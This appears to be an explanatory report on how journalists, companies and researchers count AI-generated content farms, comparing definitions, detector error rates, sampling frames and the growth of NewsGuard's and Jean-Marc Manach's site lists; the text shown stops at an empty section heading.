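# Measuring the spread of AI-generated content farms

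## What AI content farms are and what is being counted

An AI content farm is a website that publishes large amounts of text written by language models, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, without telling its readers. Most such sites exist to earn advertising money. They look like sites written by people, such as a local news site with named reporters or a cookery blog with a friendly author. The text costs almost nothing to make, so a site can turn a profit even if each article draws only a handful of visitors. Since 2023, journalists, companies and academics have tried to measure how many of these sites there are and how much of the web they make up, but their estimates differ very widely.

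### A typical farm

NewsGuard (2026), a company that rates the reliability of news sites and sells the data to advertisers and technology firms, describes a typical AI content farm as having a generic name, such as Times Business News or Business Post, and publishing dozens of new articles a day. In October 2025, one such site, "News 24", published a story claiming that Coca-Cola had threatened to drop its Super Bowl sponsorship if the rapper Bad Bunny performed at half-time. Coca-Cola does not sponsor the Super Bowl. Ads for Expedia, AT&T, Skechers and other large brands ran beside the story. The brands probably didn't know, because such ads usually arrive through programmatic advertising, the automated buying and selling of ad space, in which the advertiser seldom picks the website.

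AI content farms often invent their authors. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) traced eighteen sites to a single account with AdSense, Google's advertising service for website owners. Each site credits all its articles to one fictitious writer with a machine-made portrait and a bland biography. Each covers a narrow subject, such as eggs, and holds between 8,358 and 26,316 posts. A person writing one post a day would need almost 23 years to fill the smallest site. The French investigative journalist Jean-Marc Manach has seen 500 articles published under a single byline in one day, including several versions of the same story. He told Jordaan (2026), in *He’s found 15 000+ fake AI news sites*, that the aim was to raise the odds that Google Discover, a feed of suggested articles, would recommend one.

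Some farms began as real publications. Harrison Dupré and Christian (2026), in *How Three Brothers Built an AI Slop Empire*, described Brown Brothers Media, which buys established sites on subjects such as space travel or parenting and fills them with machine-written articles, many thousands a month by the reporters' count. In 2025 the company boasted of more than 50 million page views a month across its network, which outsiders can hardly check. Two weeks after the investigation appeared, Harrison Dupré and Christian (2026) reported in *That Company That Buys Struggling News Sites* that the company had since halted publishing, at least for a time.

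Advertising is the most common motive, but there are others. Press Gazette's *French journalist who uncovered 4000 fake AI news websites* describes operators who earn money from "backlinking", or placing links that raise other people's sites in search rankings. NewsGuard ties 358 of the sites it has identified to Storm-1516, a pro-Russian influence operation that builds imitations of local newspapers.

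### Content farms before language models

Content farms existed before language models. In the late 2000s, companies such as Demand Media, which owned the how-to site eHow, tracked what people searched for and paid freelancers to write matching articles. Pay could be as low as $3.50 an article, and the writers often knew little about their subjects. Press coverage of Demand Media in 2009 mentioned a figure of a million items a month. Yahoo bought a rival, Associated Content, for $90 million in 2010 and closed it in 2014. In 2011, Google released Panda, an update meant to lower the ranking of low-quality sites, which reportedly affected almost 12% of searches. Language models later removed most of the cost of paying writers for each page, which had been the main limit on how much one operator could publish.

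### Who counts, and what they report

Trackers are organisations or journalists who keep a running list of sites they have identified. The best known is NewsGuard, whose analysts started with 49 sites in seven languages in April 2023, according to Harvard Chan School's *Lessons learned*. By March 2026, its tracker page, *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation*, maintained by Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues, listed 3,006 sites in 16 languages. Manach keeps a separate list, mostly of French sites. A tracker's count includes only sites that somebody has found, and it doesn't show how many sites the tracker looked at or how many exist.

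Academic researchers, and research institutes such as Pew, usually draw a sample from the web, run detection software on the text and report the share flagged as AI-generated. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) uses the page as its unit and analyses 5.1 million of them. Other researchers count articles. Visokay and colleagues cite an audit of 186,000 articles from 1,500 American newspapers, which found signs of AI use in about 9% of them, but a newspaper that uses a chatbot to draft some of its copy is very different from a content farm.

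The share of sites is another separate measure. He and Govindan classified whole sites and found that 20.9% of those archived between January and July 2026 were AI-dominant, meaning that their prose was mostly machine-written, whatever the site's purpose. The AI-dominant sites therefore included many belonging to plumbers, heating contractors and health clinics, ordinary businesses that had apparently used a language model to write their web pages.

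Platforms count the pages and sites they act against. Google blocked or restricted more than 480 million web pages in 2025 and took action against more than 245,000 publisher sites, according to its *2025 Ads Safety Report*. These are the largest numbers on the subject, but they are of little use for counting AI content farms because they cover every kind of policy violation. Marketing-Interactive reported that most of the pages were blocked or restricted for sexual, dangerous, derogatory or misleading material. *AI slop websites rise fivefold with GEO optimization* (Flynn and Fischer, 2026) reports a figure from DoubleVerify, a firm that checks ad placements for advertisers. DoubleVerify said the number of low-quality AI sites had risen more than fivefold in the year to the second quarter of 2026, but no starting number is given, so that could mean growth from 200 sites to 1,000 or from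 20,000 to 100,000.

### A web of ten sites

A listed count, a page share and a site share can come out far apart even if nobody makes a mistake. Suppose the entire web consisted of 10 sites and 1,000 pages:

| Sites | Pages | Machine-written pages |
|---|---|---|
| One newspaper | 600 | 30 |
| One content farm, the "Metro Business Post" | 150 | 150 |
| Four small firms with five pages each | 20 | 20 |
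| Four hobby sites written by hand | 230 | 0 |
| **All ten** | **1,000** | **200** |

Three correct counts of the same ten sites can give different results. A tracker looking for AI content farms lists one site. A researcher who counts pages reports that 20% of them are machine-written. A researcher who counts sites reports 50%, because five of the ten (the farm and the sites of four small firms) have machine-written prose.

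The quantities can also change independently. If the owner of the Metro Business Post adds 1,000 machine-written pages to it, the page share rises from 20% to 60%, while the tracker still lists one site and the site share stays at 50%. If the owner instead closes the site and moves its 150 pages to 15 new web addresses, ten pages on each, the page share stays at 20%. The tracker's list grows from one site to 15 once the tracker finds the new sites, and the site share rises to 79%, or 19 of 24 sites.

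A single publisher often runs many sites. Manach told Jordaan that fewer than 300 publishers had launched more than three quarters of the sites on his list, and that about 100 of them ran networks of more than 20 sites. A tracker's total can therefore rise steeply when a few people register many domain names.

### Detectors and their errors

Unlike pages in the invented web, real pages carry no reliable label showing whether a language model wrote them. Researchers therefore use a **detector**, software that estimates this from the text alone. It looks for patterns of wording that are more common in machine prose than in human prose. People sometimes write in those patterns too, and some machine text lacks them, so a detector wrongly flags some human text and misses some machine text.

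Two rates describe the detector's errors. **Sensitivity** is the share of machine-written items that the detector correctly flags. With a sensitivity of 90%, it would catch 180 of the 200 machine-written pages in the table and miss 20. Some researchers instead report the share missed, called the false-negative rate, which here is 10%. The **false-positive rate** is the share of human-written items that the detector wrongly flags. At 5%, it would flag 40 of the 800 human-written pages.

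The detector flags 220 pages in all. The **flagged share**, the raw proportion of sampled items that a detector flags, is 22%. **Prevalence**, the true proportion of machine-written items in a defined population, is 20%. The two are close here only because the misses and false alarms happen to offset each other. If people had written every page on the web, the same detector would still flag 50 pages in 1,000, and a reader who mistook the flagged share for prevalence would conclude that machines wrote 5% of the web.

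It is not always clear which of the two a published figure is. Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI* (2026) applies a detector called Open Pangram to 490,000 English-language pages and reports the shares flagged. Pew warns that detectors sometimes misclassify individual documents, both human-written and machine-written.

### Samples, stock and flow

Researchers cannot test the whole web, so they test a sample. The list or archive from which they draw it is the **sampling frame**. For example, a telephone survey that takes its numbers from a printed directory uses the directory as its frame, so it cannot reach anyone whose number is unlisted.

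Web-wide estimates usually use **Common Crawl** as their frame. It is a public archive of crawls of the open web, in which a program visits pages and saves copies. Common Crawl completes a crawl roughly every month and includes only publicly accessible pages. Pew Research Center notes in its methodology that sites behind a paywall or login are therefore probably under-represented. If the newspaper in the ten-site web were behind a paywall, its 600 mostly human-written pages would drop out of the frame. Machines wrote 170 of the remaining 400 pages, so the page share would rise from 20% to 42.5% even though the web's content had not changed.

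The machine-written share depends on the dates counted as well as on coverage. The **stock** is everything online at a given date, and the **flow** is what was published in a given period. Suppose machines wrote 200 of the 1,000 pages in the table, including 60 of the 100 published this month. The machine-written share is then 20% of the stock and 60% of the flow. Old pages stay online for years and most predate language models, so the share of the stock changes slowly, while the share of the flow can change fast.

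Pew Research Center found signs of AI authorship on about 10% of the pages it sampled in July 2026, but on 35% of those with a publication date after ChatGPT's launch, according to Search Engine Journal's *1 In 10 Webpages Shows Signs Of AI Authorship, Pew Reports*. The 35% figure may not hold for all newer pages, because Pew says only 10% to 15% of the pages in a given sample carry a publication date in their code, and those pages may differ from the rest. The figure also covers more than three years of publishing, so it is a rough guide to what is being published now.

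### Three figures from 2026

By March 2026 NewsGuard had identified 3,006 AI content farms, and by July its list, which covers 16 languages including French, had grown to 3,749. Also in July, Manach told Jordaan that he had found 15,000 AI-generated news sites in French alone. Visokay and colleagues estimated that about 24% of crawlable webpages in August contained text that a language model had written or edited. If the NewsGuard, Manach and Visokay figures all measured the spread of AI content farms, at least two of the three would have to be badly wrong.

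## Choosing a definition of an AI content farm

The 2026 figures differ so widely partly because they use different definitions. NewsGuard looks for deceptive news sites, while Visokay and colleagues count pages with AI text, regardless of who published them or why. Google and the advertising industry have their own definitions, neither of which requires the content to be machine-written.

### NewsGuard's two versions

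In May 2023, when its list stood at 125 sites, NewsGuard (2023) published a test for what it then called "Unreliable AI-generated News" sites. A site had to meet four criteria:

1. There is clear evidence that AI produces a substantial portion of the site's content.
2. There is strong evidence that the site publishes this content without significant human oversight.
3. An average reader could assume that human writers or journalists produced the content, for example because the site has the layout or the bland name of a news site.
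4. The site does not clearly disclose that AI produces its content.

NewsGuard later renamed the category "AI Content Farm", and the tracker page by Sadeghi and colleagues kept the four criteria almost word for word. But on 12 March 2026 NewsGuard announced a detection service built with the detector company Pangram Labs, and its press release listed only three criteria, omitting human oversight. The Decoder's *AI spam websites flood the web with false information* repeated the shorter version. Five days after the announcement, the tracker page still listed all four for the same 3,006 sites.

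Dropping the oversight test can only make a list longer. Suppose that 100 news sites publish mostly machine-written text, look like the work of people and disclose nothing. Editors check the articles on 30 of them, and nobody checks the other 70. The three-criteria version covers all 100. The four-criteria version covers the 70 unedited sites in principle, but it requires strong evidence that oversight is missing. If only 40 of the 70 show visible signs of neglect, an analyst who applies the rule strictly will list 40. The three-criteria version therefore adds edited sites and also unedited ones whose owners have removed the signs of neglect.

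The four-criteria definition is still the official one, and the tracker page, which Sadeghi and colleagues updated on 23 June 2026, applies it to every domain listed. But the procedure in the press release has no step for checking oversight. Pangram's software picks out sites with a substantial portion of AI text, and NewsGuard's analysts confirm the results and remove false positives. The release may have left out a criterion, or the tracker page may carry a paragraph from 2023 that no longer matches the work. It seems safer to assume that a listed site has undisclosed AI text than that anyone has established how the site is edited. The list more than doubled in the year before the release, and if the test loosened during that year, some of the growth came from the change in definition.

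### Definitions based on the text alone

When they label a site AI-dominant, He and Govindan ignore its purpose, but they exclude sites whose owners write their own text and then ask a model to polish it.

Visokay and colleagues count text that AI has polished, such as an essay that a person wrote and a chatbot tidied up. Pew Research Center looks for "significant signs of AI authorship", which sounds narrower. The difference in definition may explain part of the gap between Pew's 10% and Visokay and colleagues' 24%, although the two teams also sample pages differently and only one corrects for detector errors. Pew's restriction to English doesn't explain the gap, because Visokay and colleagues found AI text more common in English than in other languages.

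The effect of the threshold is easier to see within a single dataset. Law (2025) reported in *74% of New Webpages Include AI Content (Study of 900k Pages)* that 74.2% of pages newly created in April 2025 contained AI-generated content. Law works for Ahrefs, which sells search marketing tools. According to the breakdown that Gandon (2026) quoted on a web-standards mailing list, 2.5% of the pages were "pure AI" and 71.7% mixed human and AI text. The share of pages counted as AI-generated is therefore 2.5% or 74.2%, depending on whether the definition includes mixed pages.

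Newspapers show a smaller version of the same split. The 9% figure for American newspapers comes from an audit by Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*. The detector labelled 5.2% of the articles AI-generated and 3.9% mixed. For the mixed articles, the researchers could not tell what the AI had contributed.

Social media platforms also differ on what counts as AI-generated content. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) found that TikTok's definition covers images, video and audio with any degree of AI involvement. Pixiv, an art-sharing site, uses the term only for works made entirely or mostly by AI. Many platforms have no explicit definition.

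### Definitions based on purpose

The closest match to a content farm in Google's spam policies is "scaled content abuse", which means generating many pages "for the primary purpose of manipulating search rankings and not helping users". The rule dates from March 2024 and extends an older one on automatically generated content. Google's *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024) explained that it applies whether automation, people or both produced the pages. Such a rule could have covered the articles Demand Media's freelancers wrote, and it allows a publisher to use a language model for every page as long as the pages are useful.

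Google's examples of abuse include scraping other people's feeds, rewording or translating text automatically, and spreading pages over several sites to hide how many there are. Its guidance on generative AI also refers site owners to the instructions for its search quality raters, which cover pages made with little effort, originality or added value.

The advertising industry's category is "made for advertising". Four trade bodies, including the Association of National Advertisers (ANA), defined it in ANA's *Leading Trade Groups Define “Made For Advertising” Websites* (2023). Such a site buys visitors through clickbait ads on social networks and other websites. It then shows them so many ads that it earns more than it paid for the visit, which is why some in the trade prefer the name "made for arbitrage". The definition has five characteristics:

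- a high ratio of ads to content, usually at least twice the internet average (30% or more on a desktop computer, for example)
- ads that refresh rapidly or play automatically
- a high share of paid traffic
- generic content, often dated or recycled
- a poor, templated design

The definition contains nothing about AI, and a site needs to show only "some combination" of the five. Digiday's *MFA should stand for made for arbitrage* reported that the trade bodies deliberately left the definition open to interpretation so that each ad buyer could decide, for example, how much paid traffic to tolerate. One critic told The Drum (2023) that the guidelines mention low-quality content without clearly defining it or explaining how to assess it. Two buyers can therefore apply the same definition in good faith and block different sites.

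Many AI content farms are also made-for-advertising sites, according to NewsGuard, but the categories only overlap. A farm that gets free visitors from Google Discover has less need to buy traffic, and people can make a slideshow of celebrity photographs without a language model. DoubleVerify's newer category, "AI slop", combines the two ideas. Flynn and Fischer describe it as domains with low-quality AI-generated content, so applying the definition requires deciding what counts as low quality.

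### Five cases

The table applies these definitions to five invented sites. The fake news site, the propaganda site and the plumber's site consist entirely of undisclosed, unedited AI text. The local paper uses a language model only for its weather reports and labels them. The fifth site is an established publication whose new owner bought it, left its old articles online and has since published only undisclosed AI text.

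| Definition | Fake news site with ads | Propaganda site without ads | Plumber's site | Local paper with AI weather reports | Old title refilled with AI text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, four criteria | Yes | Yes | No | No | Probably, if nobody checks the new articles |
| NewsGuard, three criteria | Yes | Yes | No | No | Probably |
| AI-dominant site | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Only if new articles far outnumber old ones |
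| Any AI text (counts pages) | All pages | All pages | All pages | Weather pages | New pages |
| Scaled content abuse | Probably | Unclear | Probably not | No | Probably |
| Made for advertising | Probably | No | No | No | Depends on its ads and traffic |

NewsGuard's criteria don't mention money, so its list includes the Storm-1516 propaganda sites. Google's rule is harder to apply to propaganda. Operators may well break it if they want high search rankings, but they may not if they only need an official-looking page for social media accounts to link to.

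The plumber's site falls outside NewsGuard's category because it isn't a news or information site. Although a model wrote all its text, the site probably doesn't break Google's rule either, since a few pages about boiler repairs help customers find a plumber. If the same plumber had a model write a page for each of 300 towns, all leading to one booking form, Google could treat them as scaled content or as "doorway" pages, which exist to funnel searchers to a single destination.

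Advance Publications, which owns several large regional news sites and discloses AI use in its weather reports, is a real case similar to the local paper. Russell and colleagues found AI use in 81% of its weather articles. A count of AI-generated pages would include those articles, though few people would call the newspapers content farms for publishing them.

The refilled title is the most awkward case. Harrison Dupré and Christian documented such purchases at Brown Brothers Media, and old web addresses are common among AI-dominant sites. Of the 2,470 such sites that He and Govindan found through Bing searches, 1,669 had at least one archived page from before 2023. Some addresses had lapsed and were later reused. CGS.org, for example, once belonged to the nonprofit Center for Governmental Studies and later hosted blog posts on subjects from weather to tattoos. Google has a separate rule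 against buying an expired domain and filling it with worthless content to manipulate rankings. That rule doesn't seem to cover a title that changes hands while still publishing, because its domain hasn't expired.

### What an outsider can check

Anyone can read a site's text, look for a disclosure and examine its layout, but these criteria still need some judgement. A reader can only estimate from the text whether AI wrote it, and whether they find a disclosure depends on where they look. Russell and colleagues checked 200 articles that their detector had flagged and found a disclosure in seven, while 12 of the newspapers had a public policy allowing AI use. A tracker that accepts a policy page as disclosure will exempt different sites than one that requires a label on each article.

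The law may change how many sites disclose their use of AI. The European Union's AI Act requires users of AI systems to disclose certain AI-generated text on matters of public interest, with some exceptions. Sekwenz (2026), in *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?*, argues that the main difficulty is deciding when content is generated or manipulated enough to trigger such a duty. A farm that adds a clear label no longer meets NewsGuard's fourth criterion, even though its articles are unchanged.

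Outsiders can't directly observe a site's editorial oversight, so they have to infer it. NewsGuard's first report on the subject pointed to articles on BestBudgetUSA.com containing phrases such as "I am not capable of producing 1500 words", which an editor who had read the article would surely have removed. He and Govindan found a similar trace on RAMIndustries.com, where every car-maintenance guide began with a stray piece of code formatting. Such leftovers are good evidence of neglect, but their absence proves little, because an operator can delete them with a simple search-and-replace. High output is another clue, since nobody can properly check 500 articles a day under one byline.

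Intent is even harder to judge. An outsider can count the ads on a page but has to estimate how much of the traffic the owner bought. A site without ads may still have a commercial purpose. He and Govindan found 32 near-identical AI-dominant sites that looked like harmless blogs on jewellery, science or lifestyle and had no ads or affiliate links. All of them linked to sites in SAPE, a Russian network whose members pay for links to raise their search rankings. The researchers also found AI-dominant blogs on bird care and board-game rules for which they could identify no financial motive.

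### How much is a "substantial portion"?

NewsGuard's first criterion has no numerical threshold, and the company's wording has varied. NewsGuard described its first 125 sites as "entirely or mostly" AI-generated, which implies more than half. In the NewsGuard article *Watch Out*, O’Connor (2024) used "significant portion" in the criteria and described sites that "predominantly" publish AI-generated news. In its 2026 press release, NewsGuard leaves the measurement to Pangram's software and gives no cut-off.

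Suppose the refilled title has 10,000 old articles by human reporters, and the new owner has added 2,000 AI articles. AI articles make up 17% of the site, but 100% of what it has published since the sale. An analyst who reads the front page will list the site as a content farm, but one who samples the whole archive may not. The analysts would also have to agree on whether an article with two AI paragraphs counts as an AI article. If they don't write these decisions down, a second team can't rebuild the list from the same websites, and the total may change only because the analysts have started classifying sites differently.

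The lack of a numerical threshold for AI use matters most for real newspapers. Russell and colleagues found two newspaper groups with detected AI use above 15%. An undisclosed rate like that would be enough to make an edited local paper a content farm under NewsGuard's three criteria if the threshold were 10%, but not if it were 50%. A rule such as "at least half of the articles from the past 90 days" would be arbitrary, but anyone could apply it.

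### Narrow or broad

A narrow definition suits lists that people act on. Advertisers use NewsGuard's data to withhold their ads, so a newspaper listed by mistake can lose income. Requiring evidence on several criteria makes such mistakes less likely, and NewsGuard also committed in 2023 to seeking comment from owners it could identify before publishing a rating. However, a narrow definition misses sites whose operators hide the signs of automation, and the list will miss more of them as operators get better at hiding those signs.

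With a broad definition, researchers don't have to guess a site's motive, so they can apply it to millions of pages. It also suits questions where motive is irrelevant. Visokay and colleagues are partly concerned with the text that future language models will learn from, and a plumber's AI-written page matters as much there as a content farm's. Honest sites can also harm readers. Russell and colleagues found that newspaper articles flagged as AI-generated were 8.2 times as likely as those labelled human-written to contain hallucinated claims, which are false statements that a model makes up.

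The broadest definitions fail to distinguish between sites. If three quarters of new pages contain some AI text, as Law reported, a definition that counts any AI text includes many pages whose writers just asked a chatbot to fix their grammar. The narrow definition is better for counting content farms because mass production and concealment distinguish a farm from other sites that use AI. Trackers could make it more useful by publishing their findings on each criterion separately: the AI share in a dated sample of articles, any disclosure, the number of ads and the evidence about editing. Researchers who distrusted the judgements about oversight could then exclude them and recount.

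## Building a list of sites

There is no register of all the news sites on the web, so trackers have to find sites before they can check whether they meet a definition. NewsGuard and Manach have found theirs by searching for phrases that chatbots leave behind, monitoring alerts and readers' reports, looking for other sites with the same owner, and, more recently, running a detector over whole domains. Each method turns up some farms easily and misses others almost entirely, so the length of a list depends a good deal on how its makers searched.

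### Leftover phrases

In early 2023, when ChatGPT declined a request or reached a limit, its output often contained stock wording such as "as an AI language model" or "my cutoff date in September 2021". Careless operators published this output as articles. Sadeghi and Arvanitis (2023), in *Rise of the Newsbots*, explained how NewsGuard's analysts used it to build the company's first list:

1. They searched Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and a media monitoring platform for phrases that chatbots commonly produce.
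2. They looked for similar phrases in the other articles on each site they found.
3. They pasted articles into GPTZero, an early detector, to help confirm that the site was mostly or entirely machine-written.

All 49 sites on that list had published at least one error message. CountyLocalNews.com had one in a headline, which began "Death News : Sorry, I cannot fulfill this prompt". Other sites had unfinished templates. The About page of HistoryFact.in still had blanks for the founder's name and founding date.

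A leftover chatbot phrase is strong evidence that a page was AI-generated, since a reporter has little reason to write one except in an article about chatbots. But the search misses any operator who reads the output once before publishing it, and it misses pages that search engines haven't indexed. Analysts also need the right phrases in every language they cover, and the phrases go out of date. A search for "September 2021" finds farms that used a model from that period and few that opened recently.

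### Alerts, readers and rankings

Manach started with Google Alerts, a service that emails people links to new pages on subjects they choose. In early 2024 the alerts began linking to news sites he had never heard of, and he discovered that their journalists didn't exist. He told Jordaan that many of the articles were translations from outlets such as Politico and Euronews, or paraphrases of French reporters' work.

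An alert can catch a content farm that has never published an error message, but it covers only the subjects its user has picked. A journalist with alerts about surveillance won't be notified of a content farm about eggs.

Readers now help find sites through a free browser extension from Next, the French technology news outlet where Manach works. The extension warns them when they open a site on his list and lets them report others. Users have submitted more than 5,000 reports so far, according to *IA et faux médias* (Truong, 2026), an article that Wikimédia France wrote jointly with Next's editors. Readers can only report sites that they both visit and distrust, so the reports leave out the most convincing farms and the ones that nobody reads.

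A tracker could instead check the sites that Google recommends most, but that would miss even more. In the slide presentation *Mesurer l'impact des Sites Gen IA*, Krug and Manach (2025) reported that 251 of the 8,900 sites then on Manach's list had appeared in the top 1,000 on Google Discover. Checking only that ranking would have missed the other 97%.

### From one site to its siblings

Once Manach suspects a site, he looks up the publisher named in its legal notice and checks what else that publisher runs. He searches WHOIS, the public database of domain registrations, for other addresses with the same owner, and he looks for sites that share an advertising ID. In *Journalist says 4,000 fake AI news websites created to game Google algorithms* (Waugh, 2025), Manach says the 70 or so sites he found first eventually led him to more than 4,000 others.

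According to the Online Journalism Awards' *Kate Knibbs covers the Generative AI Media Muck*, Kate Knibbs of WIRED began with the Hairpin, a defunct independent blog whose address had been reused for machine-written articles. She then identified an entrepreneur in Serbia who operated more than 2,000 such "zombie" sites, including that of the former Hong Kong newspaper Apple Daily. His network was nearly twice as large as NewsGuard's entire list, which had 1,121 sites in November 2024.

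Finding sites through a shared owner works badly when an operator has only one site, or uses private registration and a separate advertising account for each site. It can also add legitimate sites to the list. A media group may own both an AI-filled site and a properly staffed one, so each site found this way still needs its own check.

### Detector first, analysts second

In 2023, NewsGuard's analysts found the sites and a detector helped confirm them. In the system NewsGuard announced in March 2026, Pangram's software finds the sites first and analysts then check them, so the list can now include farms with tidy copy and no leftover chatbot phrases.

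The analysts can remove a site that the software flagged wrongly, but they never see a farm that it failed to flag. NewsGuard also gave no figure for how many domains the software scanned. A list of 3,006 farms would be about 30% of the sites scanned if there were 10,000 of them, but 0.3% if there were a million.

### How NewsGuard's count grew

NewsGuard's second count, 18 days after its first, found 125 sites, up from 49. MediaPost reported a 155% increase and noted that the list now covered ten languages, up from seven. Some of the 76 additional sites may have launched between the counts, but analysts who had just learned what to search for would have found more the second time even if none had.

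By February 2024 the total was 713 sites in 15 languages, The Guardian (Nigeria) reported. O'Connor gave the figure for November 2024, when NewsGuard still included leftover chatbot phrases among its examples of evidence that nobody was editing a site. The most recent available figure is 3,749, which Jordaan cited in July 2026.

| Date | Sites on NewsGuard's list | Average net gain per month since the previous date |
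|---|---|---|
| 1 May 2023 | 49 | – |
| 19 May 2023 | 125 | (76 in 18 days) |
| 22 February 2024 | 713 | 64 |
| 11 November 2024 | 1,121 | 47 |
| 12 March 2026 | 3,006 | 118 |
| 15 July 2026 | 3,749 | 181 |

In its March 2026 announcement, NewsGuard put the growth at 300 to 500 new sites a month. That rate can't have held for the whole preceding year, because even 300 a month would have added 3,600 sites, more than the entire list. NewsGuard also said that the total had more than doubled in a year, so it must have been below 1,503 in March 2025. If the list hadn't shrunk since November 2024, when it had 1,121 sites, the net gain over the year was between about 1,500 and 1,900 sites, or 125 to 157 a month.

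The higher rate presumably describes the last few months before the announcement, when Pangram's software was probably already in use. Running a new detector on a backlog of old sites produces an initial burst of additions, even if operators are launching farms at a steady pace. There may well have been more new farms too, but the total doesn't show how much each cause contributed. NewsGuard could separate the two by publishing the date on which each listed site first carried AI text. If most of the recent additions had started carrying it in 2024, the acceleration would mainly reflect better searching.

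The July figure implies a slower pace, since the list gained 743 sites in about four months, or roughly 180 a month. NewsGuard may have deleted some old sites while adding new ones, and the figure may have been a few weeks old when Jordaan used it. But the figure would have to date from late May to fit a net gain of 300 a month.

NewsGuard may also have changed what it puts on the list. When the total stood at 957, the tracker page mentioned a network of 167 Russian-linked sites separately from the main count, although Sadeghi and colleagues described those sites as primarily using AI to generate their content. The March 2026 list did include 358 sites tied to Storm-1516, which made up 12% of the total. If NewsGuard later moved the earlier network into the main list, the total rose by 167 even though those sites already existed.

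### Manach's French list

Manach's journalism students helped him early on, as did the fact-checkers at the newspaper Libération from autumn 2024. Next published the first articles on the investigation in early 2025, when the list reached 1,000 sites, and has since published about 60. The list has grown much faster than NewsGuard's. *Les sites d’information générés par l’IA poursuivent leur progression* (2026), a July press release from GESTE, a French association of online publishers, put the list at nearly 15,000 sites. By 12 November it had nearly 20,000, according to Truong.

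| Date | Sites on Manach's list | Publishers identified |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | about 75 | |
| September 2024 | more than 250 | |
| December 2024 | more than 500 | |
| Early 2025 | 1,000 | |
| July 2025 | more than 4,000 | 120 |
| December 2025 | 8,900 | more than 200 |
| July 2026 | about 15,000 | fewer than 300, behind over 75% of the sites |
| November 2026 | nearly 20,000 | |

Manach doesn't use detectors, because he thinks they produce too many false positives and false negatives. He told Jordaan that he looks more at metadata than at content, and that he wants several signs to agree before he lists a site. He counts how many articles each author publishes and at what hours, and checks whether the author exists anywhere else. He also looks for heavy formatting and question-and-answer sections. Waugh treats photographs with no named photographer or agency as another warning sign.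 None of these signs is conclusive. A real freelancer may have no online profile, and some operators now create fake LinkedIn pages for their invented journalists.

Wikipedia's volunteers have checked part of the list. In 2025, Next gave them the names of just over 800 listed sites that the encyclopedia cited as sources, and they found no false positives, according to Truong. A common rule of thumb is that if a random sample contains no errors, the true error rate is probably below three divided by the sample size. Here that would be 3/800, or just under 0.4%, which is about 75 sites in a list of 20,000.

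The uncertainty is larger than that. The 800 sites weren't a random sample, and they came from a list less than half as long as the present one. The volunteers were also deciding whether each site could serve as a source, and a site can fail that test for reasons unrelated to AI. Still, if the method often listed real newspapers, there would probably have been at least a few complaints. A larger check is now possible. LaLIST's *Sites d’infos générés par IA* (2026), a summary of Next's reporting, noted in November that Wikipedia had found references to 2,187 of the listed sites.

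The publisher figures show how concentrated the business is. If fewer than 300 publishers launched more than three quarters of 15,000 sites, they averaged at least 37 sites each. Network sizes vary widely, and Manach told Jordaan that some networks contain more than 100 sites and some more than 10,000. If all the sites in a network of 10,000 were on a list of 15,000, one operator would account for two thirds of the list. Many of the addresses in such a network may not be news sites and so may not qualify, but the published figures don't show whether this is the case.

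New publishers explain only part of the list's growth. Between July and December 2025, the number of sites more than doubled, while the number of publishers he had identified rose by about two thirds. Readers' reports can't explain most of the growth either. Truong mentions dozens of new reports a week, but even 99 a week would come to fewer than 1,800 in the 18 weeks between GESTE's figure and Truong's, while the list grew by about 5,000. Much of the difference probably comes from whole networks added at once.

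### One language against sixteen

Manach's French list is now more than five times as long as NewsGuard's list for all 16 languages.

Much of the gap probably comes from where each tracker searched. Manach told Jordaan that, besides the French sites, he had found about 1,500 in English, more than 200 in German and 130 in Spanish. If his list reflected the web as a whole, French farms would outnumber English ones by ten to one, which is hard to believe. He works in French, his readers browse in French, and the networks he follows mostly have French owners. NewsGuard spreads its analysts over 16 languages and has other work to do, so an effort like Manach's in English might produce a list at least as long as his.

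France may also have an unusual number of farms. Manach told Waugh that French search-marketing specialists began selling YouTube tutorials on how to "hack" Google Discover with generative AI in 2023 and 2024. By mid-2025, some operators called the French market overcrowded and were looking at other countries.

The two trackers also apply different criteria. In December 2025, Krug and Manach described the listed sites as "wholly or partly" AI-generated, while GESTE and Truong later used "mostly". NewsGuard's official definition is stricter because of its oversight test. Manach also includes link farms, which are networks built for backlinking and need hardly any readers. Such sites matter less to NewsGuard's customers. In 2023 the company said that its analysts were giving AI sites full ratings as the sites gained engagement, so sites without an audience were a low priority.

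### Estimating the sites on neither list

Researchers can use two incomplete lists of sites to estimate how many sites appear on neither. Ecologists developed the method, called **capture-recapture**, to count animals. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back and later catch a second batch. If a fifth of the second batch carry marks, the first catch was probably about a fifth of the fish in the lake.

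Suppose that one tracker lists 1,000 farms, another lists 600, and 120 sites are on both lists. The first tracker has found 120 of the second tracker's 600 sites, or 20%. If the first tracker is equally good at finding farms in general, its 1,000 sites are 20% of the total, which is therefore 5,000:

1,000 × 600 / 120 = 5,000

Together the two lists contain 1,480 different sites (1,000 + 600 − 120), so about 3,520 farms are on neither. Because chance affects the overlap, the 95% range for the total is roughly 4,200 to 5,700. That range accounts only for chance, and the error can be much larger if the method's assumptions are wrong.

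The main assumption is that finding a site by one route makes it no more or less likely to turn up by the other. This fails when both trackers rely on the same search engines. Suppose there are 5,000 farms, but only 2,000 ever appear in search results, and both trackers find all their sites by searching. The first finds 1,000 of the 2,000 visible farms, or half. The second finds 600, and about half of those, 300, will already be on the first list. The formula now gives 1,000 × 600 / 300 = 2,000, so the estimate leaves out the 3,000 farms that don't appear in searches. Real lists have this problem, since NewsGuard's first searches and Manach's alerts both went through Google.

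Other mistakes make the estimate too high. Two trackers who specialise in different languages will share few sites however thoroughly they work. If the lists above had only 12 sites in common, the formula would give 50,000. Differing definitions also inflate the estimate. If 300 of the second tracker's 600 sites don't meet the first tracker's criteria, they could never have been on both lists, and removing them lowers the estimate from 5,000 to 1,000 × 300 / 120 = 2,500.

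A fair comparison of NewsGuard's list with Manach's would use only French sites, one set of criteria and the same date. Both trackers have relied on Google, so even then the resulting count would more likely be a minimum than a best estimate.

### Dead sites and wrong entries

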